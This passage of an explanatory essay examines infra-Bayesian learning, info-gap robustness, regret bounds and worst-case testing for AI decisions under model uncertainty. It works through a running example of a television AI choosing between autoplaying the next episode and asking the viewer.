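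The post also describes an algorithm that suggests a repair. It keeps many hypotheses and makes a prediction only when the leading ones agree, so one good hypothesis among a hundred is enough to stop the others from misleading anyone. A television's AI could similarly act only when all its models of humans recommend the same policy, and otherwise consult the viewer. If one model assumes b = 0 and recommends autoplay, while another assumes b = 2 and recommends asking, the AI would consult the viewer. However, a single bad model can force a consultation whenever it disagrees with the good one. And if the models differ only in β, with values of 0.5, 1 and 2, they all recommend autoplay, and the AI never consults the viewer.

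### Infra-Bayesianism

One research programme, infra-Bayesianism, assumes that the truth is not among the AI's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor presented it in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, as a remedy for a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if it gave the true hypothesis some probability at the start.

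In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) shows what can go wrong otherwise. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner is wrong about the mechanism, but its estimate settles at one half, which is tolerable. If the coin instead gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the learner puts the chance of heads at 67% after the first seven flips, just before eight tails. It then puts the chance of tails at 65%, just before 16 heads, and more data never correct the problem.

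Gelb argues that an AI in the real world is always in this position. No agent can hold a complete model of something more complex than itself, and the world contains the agent along with people and other machines that are modelling it.

*Infra-Bayesianism* uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action by its worst expected reward over the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects the robot moves, but only a set of probability distributions can describe the people.

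For the television, a hypothesis might be that the viewer sleeps between 5.5 and 8 hours on average after autoplay, and between 6.5 and 7.5 after being asked. The hypothesis doesn't have to explain why. If the aim is more sleep, the agent asks, because asking guarantees an average of at least 6.5 hours and autoplay only 5.5.

The agent doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true, so it has to learn. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, measure how well it does by its regret over T rounds:

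regret = T × G − expected total reward,

where G is the best average reward that somebody who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the sleep example, G is 6.5 hours. They give a learner whose regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on that shortfall falls to about a tenth.

This relaxes the second premise, because the AI needs only one hypothesis that is correct in what it claims and can leave the rest of the viewer's psychology unspecified. Appel and Kosoy also let the probabilities change from round to round in response to everything that has happened so far, provided they stay within the set.

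But infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of judging whether the requirement is met. In both papers, the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. A television can calculate a reward based on hours of sleep if it has a way to measure them, but it can't calculate one based on Δ.

### The size of the error

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the error is smaller than the robustness, and viewing records can't support that premise because every pull predicts the same 80%. In the television example, the premise is also equivalent to the conclusion. The value of autoplay is 1.386 − b, so saying that b is below the robustness of 1.386 is the same as saying that autoplay does no harm. For a designer with no independent evidence about b, the info-gap calculation only clarifies what they would have to believe.

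Independent evidence can come from tasks where somebody already knows the person's considered judgement. Suppose the viewer decides, calmly and over several mornings, that certain series are worth exactly as much to them as an early night. For those series Δ = 0, so any tendency to keep watching is due to the pull. If the viewer watches on 146 of 200 such evenings, or 73%, the pull is

b = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99,

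with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.3. The whole interval is below 1.386, so the designer has some reason to think autoplay does no harm. With only 100 evenings and the same percentage, the upper limit would be about 1.5, which is too high.

Asking takes much less evidence to justify. At V = 0 it tolerates a pull of up to 3.386, and even 20 test evenings, 15 of them with another episode, would put the upper limit on the pull well below that. A robust policy is easier to defend because it needs only a rough measurement of the error.

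The designer still has to assume that the pull is about the same for other series. Ben-Haim illustrates the general difficulty with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each also fits the description "green until some future date and blue afterwards", and the observations alone do not show which description will hold in the future. Similarly, a pull of 1 for the tested series and 3 for all others would fit the tests perfectly. The designer can reduce the risk by testing thrillers with cliffhangers as well as gentle documentaries, but has to judge which differences between series matter.

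### People who learn

Even an accurate measurement of the pull may go out of date. One reason is what Ben-Haim calls *Shackle-Popper indeterminism*, after the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, who developed the idea independently. People act on what they know, as when someone takes an umbrella after learning that it will rain (Ben-Haim, 2018, *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*). Nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully predict how they will act then.

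A viewer might read a book about sleep, or discover that leaving the remote in the kitchen makes it easier to stop. A human model written beforehand has no term for either. Raising the horizon h may not help, because it only allows for larger errors of the kinds the designer thought of.

The argument shows that predictions of behaviour are incomplete, but not that the surprises are large. An info-gap model can cover a discovery that nobody foresaw. For example, if keeping the remote in the kitchen only weakens the pull, some value of b describes the result. The indeterminism most undermines a guarantee when a discovery changes the form of the viewer's behaviour, or when the guarantee is supposed to last for years.

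The AI can cause such changes itself. Appel and Kosoy note that people's behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with a robot in ways that are hard to predict. The Netflix experiment is good evidence that an automated feature changes what people do, but it did not test whether long exposure to the feature changes what they want.

A growing pull can also make a harmful policy look safer. Suppose a viewer's pull is 1.5, so Δ is −0.114, and the designer believes that no pull exceeds 2. The computed robustness of autoplay is only 1.386, so the designer rightly distrusts it but allows a trial. During the trial the pull grows to 2.5, and the viewer watches on 92% of evenings. The AI infers that Δ is 2.386, which raises the computed robustness to 2.386. The designer compares this with the old limit of 2 and approves autoplay, although Δ is still −0.114.

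Reversible policies are the best repair. If the AI turns autoplay off for a fortnight and viewing does not fall back to 80%, the designer learns that the viewer has changed and that the old limit no longer applies. Regular reversals replace a permanent guarantee with a series of short ones, each based on recent evidence. However, turning autoplay off does not necessarily undo harm the viewer has already suffered, such as failing an exam after a month of late nights.

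Autoplay might also change the viewer's considered standard, so that after a year they sincerely endorse later nights. The designer then has to decide whether the old standard or the new one counts, and a better estimate of b would not settle it.

### Searching for the worst case

For autoplay, the designer can find the worst case with a line of algebra. For more complicated policies, designers usually have to search for it. A single failure at an error of size h proves that the robustness is below h, but a search that finds no failure proves nothing about the cases it did not try.

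Suppose the bedtime reminder fails at pulls between 0.5 and 0.7, so its true robustness is 0.5. If the designer tests it at pulls of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, it passes every test, and its robustness seems to be at least 2. Testing ten pulls chosen at random between 0 and 2 would miss this flaw 35% of the time.

Flaws are much easier to miss when there are more unknowns. The analysis of the plastic latch has six, so a flaw that takes up a tenth of each range occupies only a millionth of the possibilities. A million random simulations would miss it 37% of the time, and at four minutes each they would take more than seven years.

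An incomplete search can overestimate robustness but never underestimate it, which is dangerous for anyone relying on the estimate. If 300 random tests find no failure, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cases fail, with cases weighted by their probability of being sampled. This is useful evidence, but the argument requires the policy to succeed in every case.

The repair is to prefer policies simple enough that their worst case can be proved. If a policy's value falls steadily as the error grows, checking the far end of the range is enough. If the value can change by at most L per unit of error, a test that beats the requirement by m also covers every error within m/L of the one tested. For example, the value of the policy of asking changes by 0.2 per unit and is 0.277 at a pull of 2. If the requirement is V = 0, testing at that pull covers every pull up to 2 + 0.277/0.2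 ≈ 3.39. The limit L has to come from understanding the policy, because more tests could also miss a sudden drop. It would be much harder to establish for a language model that can write almost any answer.

Kosoy and Pathak's results suggest that the computation quickly becomes difficult as the problem becomes more general. Their learner runs efficiently when the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. They prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

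### When doing nothing is harmful

An AI that can't establish the premises could retreat to doing nothing, which at V = 0 is acceptable for any pull. Sometimes that is the right response. Gelb describes a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so the bet looks slightly favourable. But a very good predictor called Omega chooses the question after foreseeing the bets and the answers. A player has only a one in four chance of being right on both questions, and otherwise Omega picks one that the player will get wrong. The expected result is

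0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

A Bayesian player who assumes that the bets cannot affect the answers keeps playing and losing. An infra-Bayesian player considers every way Omega might choose, sees that any bet could lose on average, and refuses to play.

Refusing is safe there because it causes no loss. In the television example, doing nothing is worth 0 because harm is measured relative to doing nothing, which is less reassuring. A designer who defines harm as being worse off than without the AI makes inaction harmless by definition.

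Suppose instead that 0 stands for a tolerable evening, and that the viewer often forgets to take an important medicine while watching. If doing nothing is then worth −0.5, it fails a requirement of 0 at every pull. Asking may be the most robust policy, because it interrupts the viewer and gives them a chance to remember. Some systems cannot opt out at all. A device that sets insulin doses, for example, is choosing a dose even when it gives no insulin.

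Caution also reduces reward when the danger turns out to be absent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working infra-Bayesian learner and gave it a choice between two options, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other giving the same reward with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first option also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner did not assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the Bayesian learners did, and some of their probabilities were badly wrong.

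| Worlds | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner did as well as a Bayesian who knew the odds, and far better than one who was badly mistaken about them. In the mostly safe worlds, it still avoided the better option. Its median regret there was 39.6, which equals the loss from taking the worse option 99 times at 0.4 each time. Whether protection from catastrophe justifies that loss depends on how bad the catastrophe is and how likely it is, and under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows the likelihood.

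### Comparing policies without a guarantee

Defenders of info-gap analysis can make a weaker claim that assumes much less. In a 2010 passage reproduced in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Ben-Haim says that the method lets people choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". People can choose a policy this way, but a guarantee against harm would require specifying how wrong the model is.

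For requirements below 0.5, for example, a designer can prefer asking over autoplay without estimating b. If the pull were 5, asking would be worth −0.323 and autoplay −3.614. The guarantee would fail for both policies, but the advice to choose asking would still be good.

Robustness curves can also show which assumption a decision depends on. Ben-Haim argues that because predictions are so unreliable, the main use of knowledge in human affairs is to find out where one is vulnerable to error. In his example, the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts had plenty of evidence of military preparations in Vietnam but believed that the North Vietnamese and their allies would not attack during a sacred holiday. If the analysts had changed that one belief, the same evidence would have pointed to a major attack. Ben-Haim admits that hindsight helps here. Still, the analysts could have noticed how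 much their conclusion depended on a single belief without predicting the attack. The television's designer can likewise use the curves to see how much a decision depends on the assumption that b = 0.

A comparison of this kind can still be one-sided. Ben-Haim considers five yes-or-no questions about whether a military strategy is failing. If commanders change course only when all five answers are yes, one mistaken no keeps a failing strategy in place. A rule that requires four out of five would still call for a change after one such mistake. But suppose the correct answers are three yes and two no, so that neither rule calls for a change. One mistaken yes would then trigger a change under the four-out-of-five rule, while the unanimous rule would require two. A designer who used five warning signs to decide when to switch off autoplay would face the same choice, and would have to ask the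 viewer whether losing a harmless convenience is worse than keeping a harmful one.
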